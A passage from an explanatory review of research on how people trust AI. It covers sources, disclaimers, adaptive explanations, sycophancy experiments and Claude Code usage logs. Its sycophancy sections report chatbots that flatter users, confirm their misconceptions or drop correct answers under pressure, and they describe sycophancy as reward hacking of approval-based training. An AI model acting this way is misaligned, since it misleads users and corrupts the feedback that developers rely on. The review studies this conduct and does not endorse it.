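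The experiment was also small, with 21 participants, six of whom supplied 60% of the comparisons. "Better" meant better sourced or more complete, so a person who preferred an unsourced answer may still have chosen a correct one. Several participants dismissed sources as irrelevant to matters of opinion, such as which Marvel film is best, and that is hard to call a mistake.

Sources help most when people read them. Warren and colleagues describe a study by Kim and colleagues in which checking the sources helped people judge when to rely on an AI's answer, although they still followed some wrong answers. But other research finds that people often don't open the links. One person Warren and colleagues interviewed said she would skip them if she was in a rush.

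People may also respond to sources they haven't read. In the screenshot experiment, nobody could open the source icons. People who saw them still reported slightly more initial trust than those who saw a confidence percentage, but not clearly more than those who saw no indicator. Chatbots sometimes misrepresent or invent sources, so if showing sources raises trust even when people don't read them, it could do so for good and bad answers alike.

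### Warnings

A notice that AI can make mistakes might lead people to check more or accept answers less readily, but it can't show them which answers are wrong because it applies equally to all of them. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested an instruction that they compare to chatbot disclaimers.

In one experiment, 131 people classified 216 images. Depending on the version, they either judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated or sorted geometric shapes into two types. Between one and ten days later, they classified the images again with advice from a simulated AI. The AI was right about 90% of the time at first, then its accuracy fell in steps to about 45% before returning to 90%.

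Before the second session, the researchers told all participants that the AI was very good but not perfect. They encouraged one group to use its advice. They told the other group to be cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it, and added that human intuition is a useful guide to an AI's errors. The table covers the images on which the AI's advice differed from the participant's first-session answer.

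| | Right advice adopted | Wrong advice adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Told to remain cautious | 74.4% | 34.3% |
| Told to use the advice | 74.0% | 34.8% |

Sensitivity was slightly above 1 and the criterion about −0.1 in both groups, so the warning changed neither people's ability to tell good advice from bad nor their readiness to accept advice. Some of the apparent reliance may just be people changing their minds over several days, but this should have affected both groups equally.

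Peters and Scharlau's signal detection analysis measures how well people classified the images, not how well they judged the advice. By that measure, correct advice helped the cautious group slightly less than it helped other participants, and wrong advice harmed them only slightly less, if at all. Only one of the experiment's four versions showed the benefit the researchers expected.

The warning made no clear difference to stated trust either. According to the paper's abstract, trust rose when the AI got worse, but according to its discussion, trust fell. The paper also reports that people who trusted the AI more gained more from its right advice and lost more from its wrong advice. Differences in trust between participants therefore reflected how much advice they accepted more than how well they chose which advice to accept.

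One limitation is that participants received the warning only once, while many chatbots display theirs permanently. Peters and Scharlau cite a study in which a disclaimer that stayed on screen reduced overreliance, and another in which a disclaimer shown beforehand did not change people's attitudes. But less overreliance isn't necessarily an improvement. In a study Warren and colleagues describe, highlighting the uncertain parts of an AI's answer made people accept fewer wrong answers but reject more right ones.

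*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* describes an experiment in which a more specific warning did not lower trust in a system with a serious weakness. The researchers asked 418 people in the UK to rate an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. For each lesion, participants saw the AI's melanoma score, a score for how reliable the assessment was, and a map of the parts of the image that had influenced the assessment.

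Five groups received different introductions. One group learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the AI's assessment of the same lesion. This group trusted the AI more than the group that received the least information, with average trust of about 73 compared with about 67 on a scale from 0 to 100.

The warning may not have caused the difference. People who heard it had also seen two examples of the AI's assessments, one confident and one not, unlike the low-information group. Another group that saw both kinds of example but heard nothing about distorted images averaged about 71, too close to the warned group's 73 to count as a real difference. People may also take openness about a weakness as a sign of honesty. One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees said something similar about low-confidence labels.

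The researchers conclude that the cases people saw affected calibration more than the introduction did. Each participant saw one of five sets of lesions. The choice of set explained about 31% of the variation in how far people's trust was from the AI's measured performance, while the introduction explained about 3%. But part of the 31% may arise simply because the AI's accuracy differed between sets. If everyone reported trust of 70, people whose set contained 70% correct assessments would look perfectly calibrated and people whose set contained 50% would look overtrusting, even though neither group had noticed how accurate the AI was. The sets explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

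Participants never found out which lesions were melanomas, and their calibration didn't clearly improve over the 15 cases. This fits Jones and colleagues' finding that people learn little about an advisor without ground-truth feedback. Participants also never had to accept or reject the AI's assessments, so the experiment can't show whether the warning changed how much they relied on the AI.

### Help that adapts to trust

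A further drawback of showing everyone the same explanation or warning is that people who trust an AI too little need a reason to take its advice more seriously, while people who trust it too much need a reason to doubt it. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tried to give each group what it needed.

The participants solved 30 problems in a row. Some answered school science questions, and others, who were doctors, diagnosed patients from descriptions of their symptoms. For each problem, they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and made a final decision. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. They received a ten-cent bonus for each correct decision.

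Without any extra help, trust before a decision predicted reliance well. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. Across levels of trust, the correlation between trust and switching to the AI's answer was between 0.80 and 0.95. Spillner and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.25, but they compared individual people. Srinivasan and Thomason averaged many decisions at each level of trust, which removes most of the random variation, and measured trust again after every problem.

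The researchers then added explanations written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. When a person's trust was 4 or lower, the AI gave reasons for its answer, and people rejected correct advice less often. When trust was above 8, the AI gave reasons why its answer might be wrong, which the researchers call counter-explanations, and people accepted wrong advice less often.

Srinivasan and Thomason report that adaptive help reduced inappropriate reliance, measured as the share of right advice that people rejected plus the share of wrong advice that they accepted. The reduction ranged from 9% to 38% at moments of low trust, depending on the task and on whether the AI was overconfident, and from 19% to 36% at moments of high trust.

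The clearest figures come from a later experiment in which a real language model, Llama 3.1, answered the science questions and supplied the explanations:

| | No adaptation | Adaptive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Sum of both error rates when trust was low or high | 83.5% | 68.2% |
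| Final decisions correct when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

Greater acceptance alone can't lower the sum of the two error rates in people who can't tell right advice from wrong. If such a person accepts 30% of the advice, they will reject 70% of the right answers and accept 30% of the wrong ones, which adds up to 100%. If they accept 80% of the advice, the sum is still 100%.

When people have some ability to tell right advice from wrong, however, the sum can fall without that ability improving. If a person's sensitivity and criterion are both 1, they refuse most advice, rejecting about 69% of right answers and accepting 7% of wrong ones, a total of 76%. If their criterion moves to 0 and their sensitivity stays the same, they will reject 31% of right answers and accept 31% of wrong ones, a total of 62%. This fall of 14 points is almost as large as the one in the table. The same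 would happen if someone who accepted nearly everything became more careful. Adaptive help may therefore have improved people's decisions mainly by correcting a criterion that was too strict or too lenient, without making them better at telling right advice from wrong.

The timing of the help mattered. In the main experiments, people who saw explanations with every problem did not improve as much, and the doctors among them made worse decisions than doctors who saw none. In one version with science questions, constant explanations made people with low trust reject more correct advice. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who always saw explanations came across many misleading ones and stopped believing them.

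Some of the benefit may have come from slowing people down, since those who saw a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before they could decide. Designs that make people think before they accept advice are called cognitive forcing. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that such designs reduce overreliance. One common form requires people to answer before they see the AI's advice, but it had the opposite effect in Spillner and colleagues' experiment.

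Srinivasan and Thomason also tested delays without explanations. When trust was high, a forced ten-second pause after the AI's answer appeared led people to follow wrong advice less often and make better decisions. When trust was low, a ten-second message that the AI was thinking helped little. The message came before the answer, so people couldn't use that time to compare the answer with what they knew, as they could during the pause.

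The comparison between adaptive and ordinary help is imperfect because an explanation can change how much people trust the AI on later problems. The moments of low trust in the two groups may therefore have involved different kinds of people and problems. The groups were also small, with 30 people each for the science questions and 20 for the diagnoses.

Adaptive help would be difficult to provide in an ordinary product. It requires users to report their trust repeatedly, because the researchers' attempts to infer trust from earlier answers and outcomes often missed moments when it was low or high. The participants also learned the correct answer after every problem, which chatbot users usually don't. High trust is also sometimes justified. If an AI is far more accurate than its user, showing the user arguments against its answers whenever trust is high could make decisions worse.

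### Letting users correct the system

Earlier research found that people are more willing to use an imperfect system if they can adjust it, so developers might expect users who can correct a system to trust it more. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) tested this in three experiments with systems whose accuracy stayed at 80%.

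In the first experiment, 107 people checked a system that drew boxes around faces in photographs. Some only marked each result as right or wrong, while others also corrected the boxes. The researchers falsely told half the groups that the system was learning from their feedback, but this made no difference to what people thought of it. Those who corrected the boxes took a more negative view of how the system had changed. In every group, estimates of its accuracy fell between the first round and the last.

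According to the paper's abstract, giving feedback also lowered trust, but the difference was not statistically significant in this experiment. The claim is based on the team's previous study.

The second and third experiments used a system that judged whether a passage came from a history or a computer science textbook, and highlighted the five words that had influenced it most. One group gave no feedback, another corrected the system's answers, and a third corrected the answers and also chose better words. This time, people's estimates of the system's accuracy rose over the three rounds, both among 144 crowd workers who all saw the passages in the same order and among 94 students who saw them in varying orders.

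Honeycutt and colleagues think the contrast comes from the kind of feedback people gave. A misplaced box is an obvious mistake, and correcting it makes it more memorable. Choosing the words that best identify a passage is partly a matter of opinion, so people who do it may come to see the system's reasoning as closer to their own. But this can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy estimates also rose among people who gave no feedback. The experiments also differed in that one used pictures and the others text, and only the text system showed reasons for its answers.

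The researchers had excluded anyone who failed to recognise at least 75% of the system's right answers or 75% of its mistakes. The remaining participants could therefore tell right answers from wrong ones fairly well, yet they still misjudged whether the system was getting better or worse. A company that asked them whether its product had improved could have received opposite answers about two systems that had not changed.

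### Why the results conflict

These studies reach different conclusions partly because their tasks differ. Where an AI is much better than its users, almost anything that makes them accept more advice will improve their decisions. In the logic puzzles, for example, the AI was right about twice as often as people working alone. This may also help explain why Vodrahalli and colleagues, in earlier work that Fregosi and colleagues discuss, found that making an AI look more confident than it was could sometimes improve people's decisions. The same display could make decisions worse in a task where people are as good as the AI.

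Tasks also differ in how easily people can check an answer. Most people can see whether a box surrounds a face, but few know the usual dose of a blood-pressure drug. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, people rated medical answers as less accurate than other answers. This caution may be sensible when a mistake could be dangerous, but it doesn't show that they could tell a safe dose from an unsafe one.

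Explanations and sources only help people who make the effort to read them. Łajewska and Balog chose workers who had passed a reading test and asked them to justify every choice, and Srinivasan and Thomason made people wait. Everyday chatbot use doesn't typically involve these conditions. A design that succeeds with attentive participants may therefore have little effect in a product, or may make answers look better supported to people who never check the support.

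The role of incentives is harder to judge, because none of these experiments compared different payments for the same task, and they rewarded different things. Srinivasan and Thomason paid for correct decisions, while the skin-lesion study paid a bonus to the people who best estimated the AI's accuracy. Honeycutt and colleagues provide limited evidence. Their crowd workers received a fixed payment, which gave them a reason to hurry, while their students received course credit and took longer, but both groups wrongly thought the system was improving.

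The most important difference is whether the cue carries information about which answers are right. A cue does so only if it appears more often beside right answers than beside wrong ones, or the reverse. Bayes' rule shows how much it can tell people:

odds that the answer is right, given the cue = odds before seeing the cue × (share of right answers with the cue ÷ share of wrong answers with the cue)

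Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 two-option questions and the AI is right on 70, so the odds that any one of its answers is right are 70 to 30. The table compares two high-confidence labels for a person who adopts every labelled answer and rejects the rest.

| | Informative label | Uninformative label |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers with the label (of 70) | 56 | 56 |
| Wrong answers with the label (of 30) | 6 | 24 |
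| Share of labelled answers that are right | 90% | 70% |
| Person ends up right | 80 | 62 |

The informative label appears beside 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, so seeing it multiplies the odds that an answer is right by four. The uninformative label appears beside 80% of both, so it leaves the odds unchanged. A person who accepted every answer would be correct 70 times out of 100. A person who accepted only labelled answers and rejected the rest would make 80 correct decisions with the informative label, but 62 with the uninformative one. Measuring only how often people accept labelled answers would not distinguish the two labels.

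A disclaimer that appears beside every answer gives people no information about which answers are right, and neither did the signs of confidence in Warren and colleagues' experiment. The mere presence of an explanation is also uninformative if the AI explains its wrong answers as readily as its right ones, but the content can still help if people can spot the flaws in bad explanations. A pause adds no information either, but it gives people time to use what they already know.

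Before testing a confidence label on people, developers can check whether it is informative by counting how often it appears beside right and wrong answers. They would have to repeat the count for each kind of task, because a label that is informative for history questions may be useless for drug doses.

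## Experiments in which flattery and agreement affect trust

An AI system can also gain trust through sycophancy, the tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users at the expense of accuracy. Unlike confidence labels and disclaimers, sycophancy changes the system's answers, so trust can rise while the system becomes less reliable.

Even a sensible person can come to trust a chatbot that only repeats their opinions. Suppose a user is right about 70% of a set of yes-or-no questions, and an independent advisor is right about 80%. They will agree on about 62% of the questions, and the user will be right on about 90% of those. Agreement from an independent advisor is therefore good evidence, and someone who never learns the right answers has some reason to trust advisors who agree with them. But a chatbot that repeats the user's answers agrees every time, so the user is still right on only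 70% of the questions where they agree. A user who judges advisors by how often they agree will prefer the chatbot to the independent advisor.

### How user approval can reward sycophancy

Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate or compare answers and the model becomes more likely to produce the kind they prefer. *Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024) describes sycophancy as a common example of reward hacking, in which a model scores well in a way its designers did not intend. People often prefer answers that agree with them, so a model can earn approval by agreeing with their mistakes.

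In an invented example, users state their opinion on 100 questions and are wrong on 30. They approve of 90% of answers that agree with them but only 60% of answers that correct them. A model that is always right gets 81 approvals. A model that always agrees gets 90, although it is right only 70 times, so training on approval alone would favour it.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too sycophantic. Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues recount in *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) that OpenAI blamed a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, for weakening the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

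Milder sycophancy is still common. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent 60 opening messages about economic decisions to 102 models from 17 companies, including versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. Each message included the user's leaning. Every model gave, on average, more reasons for that leaning than against it, though the researchers found no upward trend since 2024.

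### Advice about personal conflicts

The best-known evidence that sycophancy affects trust comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where members judge whether the person telling the story is in the wrong. Each participant read a reply that either took their side or told them they were at fault.

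In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. The chatbot, a version of GPT-4o, was instructed either to treat the person's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable or to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Cheng and colleagues (2025) quote both sets of instructions in an earlier version of the paper.

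Participants then filled in the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, which scores trust in a system's abilities (performance trust) separately from moral trust. The table shows how average ratings after sycophantic replies differed from those after critical ones, in one of the experiments with imagined disputes and in the live chats.

| | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Performance trust | +6% | +8% |
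| Moral trust | +6% | +9% |
| Stated likelihood of using the AI again | +13% | +13% |
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |

The 13% is a difference in average ratings, about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale in the live chats. It doesn't mean that 13% more people would come back. Nobody tracked whether participants came back.

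The effects on people's judgement were larger than those on trust. When participants in the imagined disputes wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) summarises related research in which agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. People also rated themselves as more intelligent and empathetic after talking to these chatbots.

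In one of the experiments, some participants were told that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. People trusted the supposed human more, but sycophantic replies influenced them about equally either way. A poll that found low trust in AI advice would therefore not show that people were resisting it.

Conflicts like these have no simple accuracy score, but in the imagined disputes the Reddit community's verdict serves as a substitute. Cheng and colleagues chose stories in which the community had blamed the narrator but GPT-4o had not. If the verdicts were right, people placed more trust in the wrong replies, and the extra trust fails Jacovi and colleagues' test for warranted trust. The verdicts are only a rough guide, however, because they reflect the norms of one online community that had heard one side of the story.

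The live chats included no measure of whether the chatbot's judgments were accurate. Participants described ambiguous disputes, and some had presumably behaved well. The critical chatbot had instructions to condemn them anyway, so those participants had good reason to trust it less. The chats show that people trust a chatbot more when it takes their side, but not how often that trust was misplaced.

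### Four versions of one model

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested more than two levels of agreement. They gave one model, GPT-5.4-mini, four personas:

- The objective persona had instructions to put accuracy ahead of agreement, correct mistakes directly and respectfully, and hold its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it.
- The baseline had no added instructions.
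- The soft-sycophantic persona had to begin by agreeing and raise any concerns gently.
- The hard-sycophantic persona had to support the user's view even against its own knowledge, and back down whenever the user objected.

The researchers first tested the personas without human participants. One test used ordinary knowledge questions. Another used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and had a simulated user repeatedly challenge the model's answer and argue for a different one. A third measured how often the model accepted a user's assumptions without question.

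| | Accepted the user's assumptions | Accuracy on ordinary questions | Accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 20.3% | 53.0% | 81.9% |
| Baseline | 50.5% | 54.3% | 59.6% |
| Soft-sycophantic | 58.8% | 53.6% | 44.7% |
| Hard-sycophantic | 71.6% | 53.6% | 8.7% |

The personas had about the same knowledge but differed greatly in how well they kept to correct answers under pressure. The hard-sycophantic persona's accuracy was 8.7% in a test where the simulated user always pushed it away from the right answer. With a real user, its accuracy would depend on how often the user was right.

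In the first user study, 200 people each talked with one of four AI personas about proposals for stronger social media moderation, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. They then rated their trust in the AI's information and reasoning from 1 to 5. The objective persona averaged 3.73 and the baseline 4.26, a gap of about 0.52 points after statistical adjustment. People also found the objective persona less respectful and less satisfying than each of the other three.

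The sycophantic personas did not score significantly higher than the baseline on trust, respect or satisfaction, but the baseline was already sycophantic. On a set of questions about language research, each with two possible answers, it agreed with the user's stated opinion 71.7% of the time. A model that ignored the user's opinion would agree about half the time. The objective persona agreed 54.8% of the time and the hard-sycophantic persona 89.5%.

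Talking to the objective persona may have made people less confident in their opinions. Their confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with it, compared with 3.6% with the baseline, though the evidence for this difference weakened when the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested. Participants changed their opinion ratings about equally often with all four personas.

In the second study, another 198 people wrote two emails, one about receiving the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours, and revised them with feedback from one of the personas. They added about 15 words on average with the objective persona and seven with the soft-sycophantic one, but the final emails did not differ significantly in quality. The writing tasks may have been too easy to reveal a difference.

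Naveed and Fain report trust only for the policy discussions, which had no right answer. Participants never saw the hard-sycophantic persona abandon a correct answer, so they had little chance to learn how unreliable it could be. The study shows that the more accurate persona can earn less trust, but it does not show that people would still trust that persona less after seeing both answer questions they could check.

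### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Sycophancy raised trust in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, but making the baseline more sycophantic did not detectably raise it in Naveed and Fain's. Much of the apparent conflict comes from the studies' different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with one that told people they were wrong. They checked that the sycophantic chatbot approved of users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do. The closest comparison in Naveed and Fain's study is between the baseline and the objective persona, and people also trusted the more agreeable version more in that comparison.

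Both studies therefore show that a chatbot can lose trust by disagreeing, but not that an ordinary chatbot would gain trust by flattering people more. Cheng and colleagues didn't include a neutral version for comparison because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

The studies also differ in how small an effect they could detect. The gap in performance trust in Cheng and colleagues' live chats was 0.43 points on a 0-to-7 scale, or about a quarter of a point on Naveed and Fain's scale. With about 50 people per persona, Naveed and Fain's comparison of trust in the objective persona and the baseline had a margin of error of about a quarter of a point, so they could have missed a similar gain from added sycophancy. But their results don't suggest one, because the baseline had the highest average trust of the four personas.

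The subject may also matter, since someone who has fallen out with a friend probably wants to hear that they behaved well more than someone discussing plastic bags wants agreement. Tone is another possible explanation. The objective persona was told to skip unnecessary praise as well as to correct mistakes, so people may have disliked its manner more than its disagreement.

A larger experiment supports the idea that ordinary chatbots already flatter people about as much as people like. Conlon and Schwardmann had 1,510 people make decisions such as how much money to invest or give away. Before some decisions, participants talked to either a chatbot with an ordinary level of sycophancy or a more sycophantic version. About 62% of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised supported what the user was already inclined to do, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic one.

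People found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose the same chatbot for a later conversation, although the evidence for this difference was weak. The choice had a small chance of taking effect, so it is better evidence of what people want than a rating of how likely they are to return. But Conlon and Schwardmann did not test a less sycophantic chatbot, and people may want more flattery about their friendships than about their investments.

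Their results also show that a sycophantic chatbot can be useful. On questions with correct answers, people who talked to the ordinary chatbot did somewhat better than people who decided alone. Talking to it also moved people who had leaned in opposite directions toward more similar choices, which few of the experts surveyed beforehand had expected. Some trust in such a chatbot is therefore warranted, even if part of that trust comes from flattery.

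### Flattery that people notice

Obvious flattery can reduce trust. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) showed about 1,000 people AI replies to conflicts at work or in private life. The replies ranged from critical to neutral, mildly supportive and gushing. Trust and ratings of the AI's competence were higher for neutral or mildly supportive replies than for critical ones, but fell as the praise grew stronger. The fall seemed gentler in some personal conflicts.

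This curve could explain why making a chatbot less critical raises trust while making an agreeable one more flattering does not. But each participant seems to have rated about ten replies, so excessive praise may have stood out more than it would in a single conversation.

Whether people notice flattery also depends on how the chatbot expresses it. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025), 224 people discussed self-driving cars with one of four chatbots. Two adopted the user's opinion, and two kept giving both sides. One chatbot in each pair complimented the user, and the other had a neutral tone.

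| Perceived authenticity, from 1 to 7 | Adopted the user's opinion | Gave both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary tone | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral tone | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreement seemed more genuine when it came in a neutral tone than when it came with compliments. One participant compared the complimentary, agreeable chatbot to a "yes man". Another, whose chatbot was neutral in tone, thought it agreed with him because he was making good points.

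Sun and Wang conclude that these impressions of authenticity in turn lowered or raised trust. This is less certain than the ratings in the table because it comes from a statistical model of how authenticity and trust vary together, and people who already trusted a chatbot may have found it more authentic. If the conclusion is right, quiet agreement is the more dangerous kind because it can raise trust without making people suspicious.

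Warmth can affect trust separately from agreement. In the same experiment, a complimentary tone gave people a stronger sense of dealing with someone, which went along with higher trust. Cheng and colleagues also compared friendly replies with machine-like ones and found no clear difference in trust overall. Their estimates appear to imply that siding with the user raised moral trust by about 0.6 points when the reply was machine-like, but hardly at all when it was friendly. This fits Sun and Wang's finding that people doubt agreement when it comes with warmth.

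*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that training models to be warmer increased their errors, and increased them more when users stated a belief of their own. A developer who trains a chatbot to sound caring could therefore gain users' trust while making its answers less accurate.

An early experiment showed that people can reject a chatbot that agrees too readily. Carro had 100 people answer three factual questions, such as the month Napoleon died. Half used standard ChatGPT, and half used a sycophantic version that always agreed with them. They had to consult the chatbot on the first question but could ignore it afterwards. In the standard group, 47 of 50 people followed the chatbot's answers throughout, compared with 29 of 50 in the sycophantic group.

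Half of each group saw the correct answer after each question. Among users of the sycophantic version, stated trust fell significantly only in the half who saw the answers, which fits Jones and colleagues' results on feedback. Yet some people relied on the sycophantic version without trusting it. Of those who did not see the answers, 16 kept following it to the end, though 15 of the 16 said its answers were unreliable or inaccurate. Carro acknowledges that this chatbot's agreement was highly exaggerated, so a subtler one might have kept more of its users' trust.

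### Sycophancy that goes unnoticed

The clearest case of trust failing to follow reliability comes from a small experiment by Bo and colleagues. They asked 24 students with basic knowledge of machine learning to repair two faulty programs, each with a different chatbot. Both chatbots used GPT-4.1 and received the same information about the student's misconceptions, but one confirmed the misconceptions and the other corrected them.

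Students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement in their program's performance with the correcting chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one. The 5% improvement was not clearly better than leaving the program alone. Students followed suggestions from the two chatbots about equally often, but spent more of their time following bad advice from the sycophantic one.

The students nevertheless rated the two chatbots about equally reliable, helpful and enjoyable, and 71% said they noticed no difference between them. They could see their program's scores as they worked, but because the two programs were different, they could easily have attributed a poor result to a harder problem. The experiment had only 24 students, which was enough to detect the difference in performance but might have been too few to detect a modest difference in ratings.

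Unlike Naveed and Fain, Bo and colleagues measured reliability and users' opinions in the same task. Users trusted the sycophantic chatbot about as much as the other one, when they should have trusted it less. A developer who looked only at the ratings would have concluded that the two chatbots were equally good.

### Ratings and return visits as evidence of trust

User ratings and return visits reflect whether an answer was useful, whether it was pleasant, and whether it took the user's side. If they rise after an update, the model may have become more accurate or merely more agreeable. Ratings could also fall even as a chatbot became better at defending correct answers, if its developer made it more like Naveed and Fain's objective persona.

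Even an actual return visit doesn't show that the chatbot's last answer was right. Usage figures count someone who comes back because the chatbot took their side in an argument the same way as someone who comes back because it found an error in their tax return.

Developers could learn more by separating the cases in which users started out right from those in which they started out wrong. In the invented example with 100 questions, the two models would produce these results:

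| | Always right | Always agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals when the user was right (70 questions) | 63 | 63 |
| Approvals when the user was wrong (30 questions) | 18 | 27 |
| Total approvals | 81 | 90 |
| Mistakes corrected | 30 | 0 |

All nine extra approvals come from users whose mistakes the agreeable model confirmed. Thumbs-up ratings and return-visit counts can't show this because they don't record the right answers or what users thought beforehand.

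## Records of how people use deployed AI

Companies can record what people do with an AI product over months of ordinary use, when they are doing their own work and mistakes have real consequences. In this respect, usage logs are better evidence than an experiment in which students discuss five riddles with a chatbot. But logs rarely show what people thought before they saw the AI's output, or whether the output was right. This makes it hard to tell whether people have become better at distinguishing right outputs from wrong ones or just accept more outputs overall. Logs also record reliance, which can rise even if trust does not.

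### Claude Code users approve more and interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people use Claude Code, an AI agent that edits files and runs commands for programmers. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Users can instead turn on automatic approval for all actions, and they can interrupt the agent while it works.

Among people who signed up after 19 September 2025, those with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also became more common. Users with around ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users about 9%. (A turn is the stretch of work between Claude starting and stopping.)

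Anthropic thinks users changed how they supervise the agent. New users check each action in advance and so seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude run and step in when something goes wrong. The company sees the gradual rise in auto-approval as a sign of growing trust, and Digital Watch repeated that interpretation in its headline, *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*. Anthropic also argues that regulators should not require people to approve every action, partly because experienced users supervise in other ways.

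The same figures could also mean that experienced users accept more and interrupt mostly for reasons other than spotting mistakes. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others interrupted because they had enough help already (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their requirements (5%). Only the 32% group clearly includes users correcting Claude, and some users in that group may have been adding something they forgot to mention. The published breakdown doesn't separate new users from experienced ones, so it doesn't show which kinds of interruption became more common with experience.

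The two interruption rates are also hard to compare. Someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one instead of interrupting, so some of the interruptions behind the rise from 5% to 9% may simply replace refusals. Experienced users' turns may also contain more work. Suppose a new user's turn contains 10 actions and an experienced user's contains 20. Experienced users would then interrupt slightly less often per action, once every 222 actions compared with once every 200 for new users.

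### Evidence that could decide between the explanations

The records don't show which turns were going wrong. In an invented example, 100 of every 1,000 turns contain a mistake that the user could notice. The table shows two ways the interruption rate could rise from 5% to 9%.

| | Faulty turns interrupted (of 100) | Sound turns interrupted (of 900) | Share of all turns interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
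| New user | 20 | 30 | 5% |
| Experienced user who spots more mistakes | 60 | 30 | 9% |
| Experienced user who interrupts for other reasons | 20 | 70 | 9% |

A log of interruptions would look the same for both experienced users, even though the first lets 40 faulty turns through and the second lets 80. Researchers could find many of the faulty turns by testing the finished code. For interrupted turns, they could rerun the task in a copy of the project to see what Claude would have done.

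Existing logs could also provide evidence with less effort. If Anthropic is right about the change in supervision, most of the extra interruptions should occur in sessions with auto-approval. It would help to know how often new users refuse an action when Claude asks for approval. If they approve nearly everything without reading it, they give up little real checking when they switch to auto-approval.

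Anthropic has some data on outcomes from its own staff's use of Claude Code. Between August and December 2025, the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. One would expect this if the system improved and people relied on it more as a result. However, Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, and staff may have learned to give better instructions. The success rate also covers only the hardest tasks, while the intervention figure is an average across sessions.

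### Defaults, tasks and users who leave

Every new Claude Code user starts with manual approval, so part of the rise in auto-approval may come from people who wanted it from the first day and took a while to change the setting. Anthropic acknowledges this, and could measure the effect by giving randomly chosen new accounts a different default and comparing the groups after several hundred sessions.

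A product change can also make it safer to check less. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a newer setting in which an automatic classifier screens each action for dangers such as the deletion of many files. Someone who switches to this mode may trust Claude no more than before, because they are relying partly on the classifier. Later figures on auto-approval can therefore be compared with earlier ones only if they count this mode separately.

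Experienced users may also bring harder tasks, which Anthropic says would need more human input and so more interruptions. Harder tasks could also raise auto-approval, because approving hundreds of steps by hand is tedious. Anthropic found a similar pattern among businesses that build their own products on its models, where people appeared to be involved in 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. A programmer who moved from small edits to large projects might approve less by hand without trusting Claude more than before.

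By their 750th session, people also often have a better model than they started with, so some of the extra auto-approval may be sensible. But better models don't seem to explain everything. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length of Claude's longest turns (the top 0.1%) nearly doubled, from under 25 minutes to over 45. Anthropic points out that this growth was smooth, without a jump at each new release. That is some evidence that users were also changing their habits, although growth could also be smooth if people need weeks to discover what a new model can do.

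Another problem is that dissatisfied users leave. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out must have averaged about five a day since signing up, so users at that end of the curve are unusually committed. In a hypothetical group of 100 new users, 20 always auto-approve and 80 never do. If 50 of the 80 are disappointed and leave, 20 of the remaining 50 users auto-approve, and the rate has doubled from 20% to 40% though nobody has changed their behaviour. Interruptions could rise in the same way if the people who stay were more watchful to begin with.

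To rule this out, researchers could examine the first 50 sessions of only those accounts that later reached 750. If these users already auto-approved 40% of sessions at the start, experience did not make them more likely to auto-approve.

### Checking and challenging in chatbot conversations

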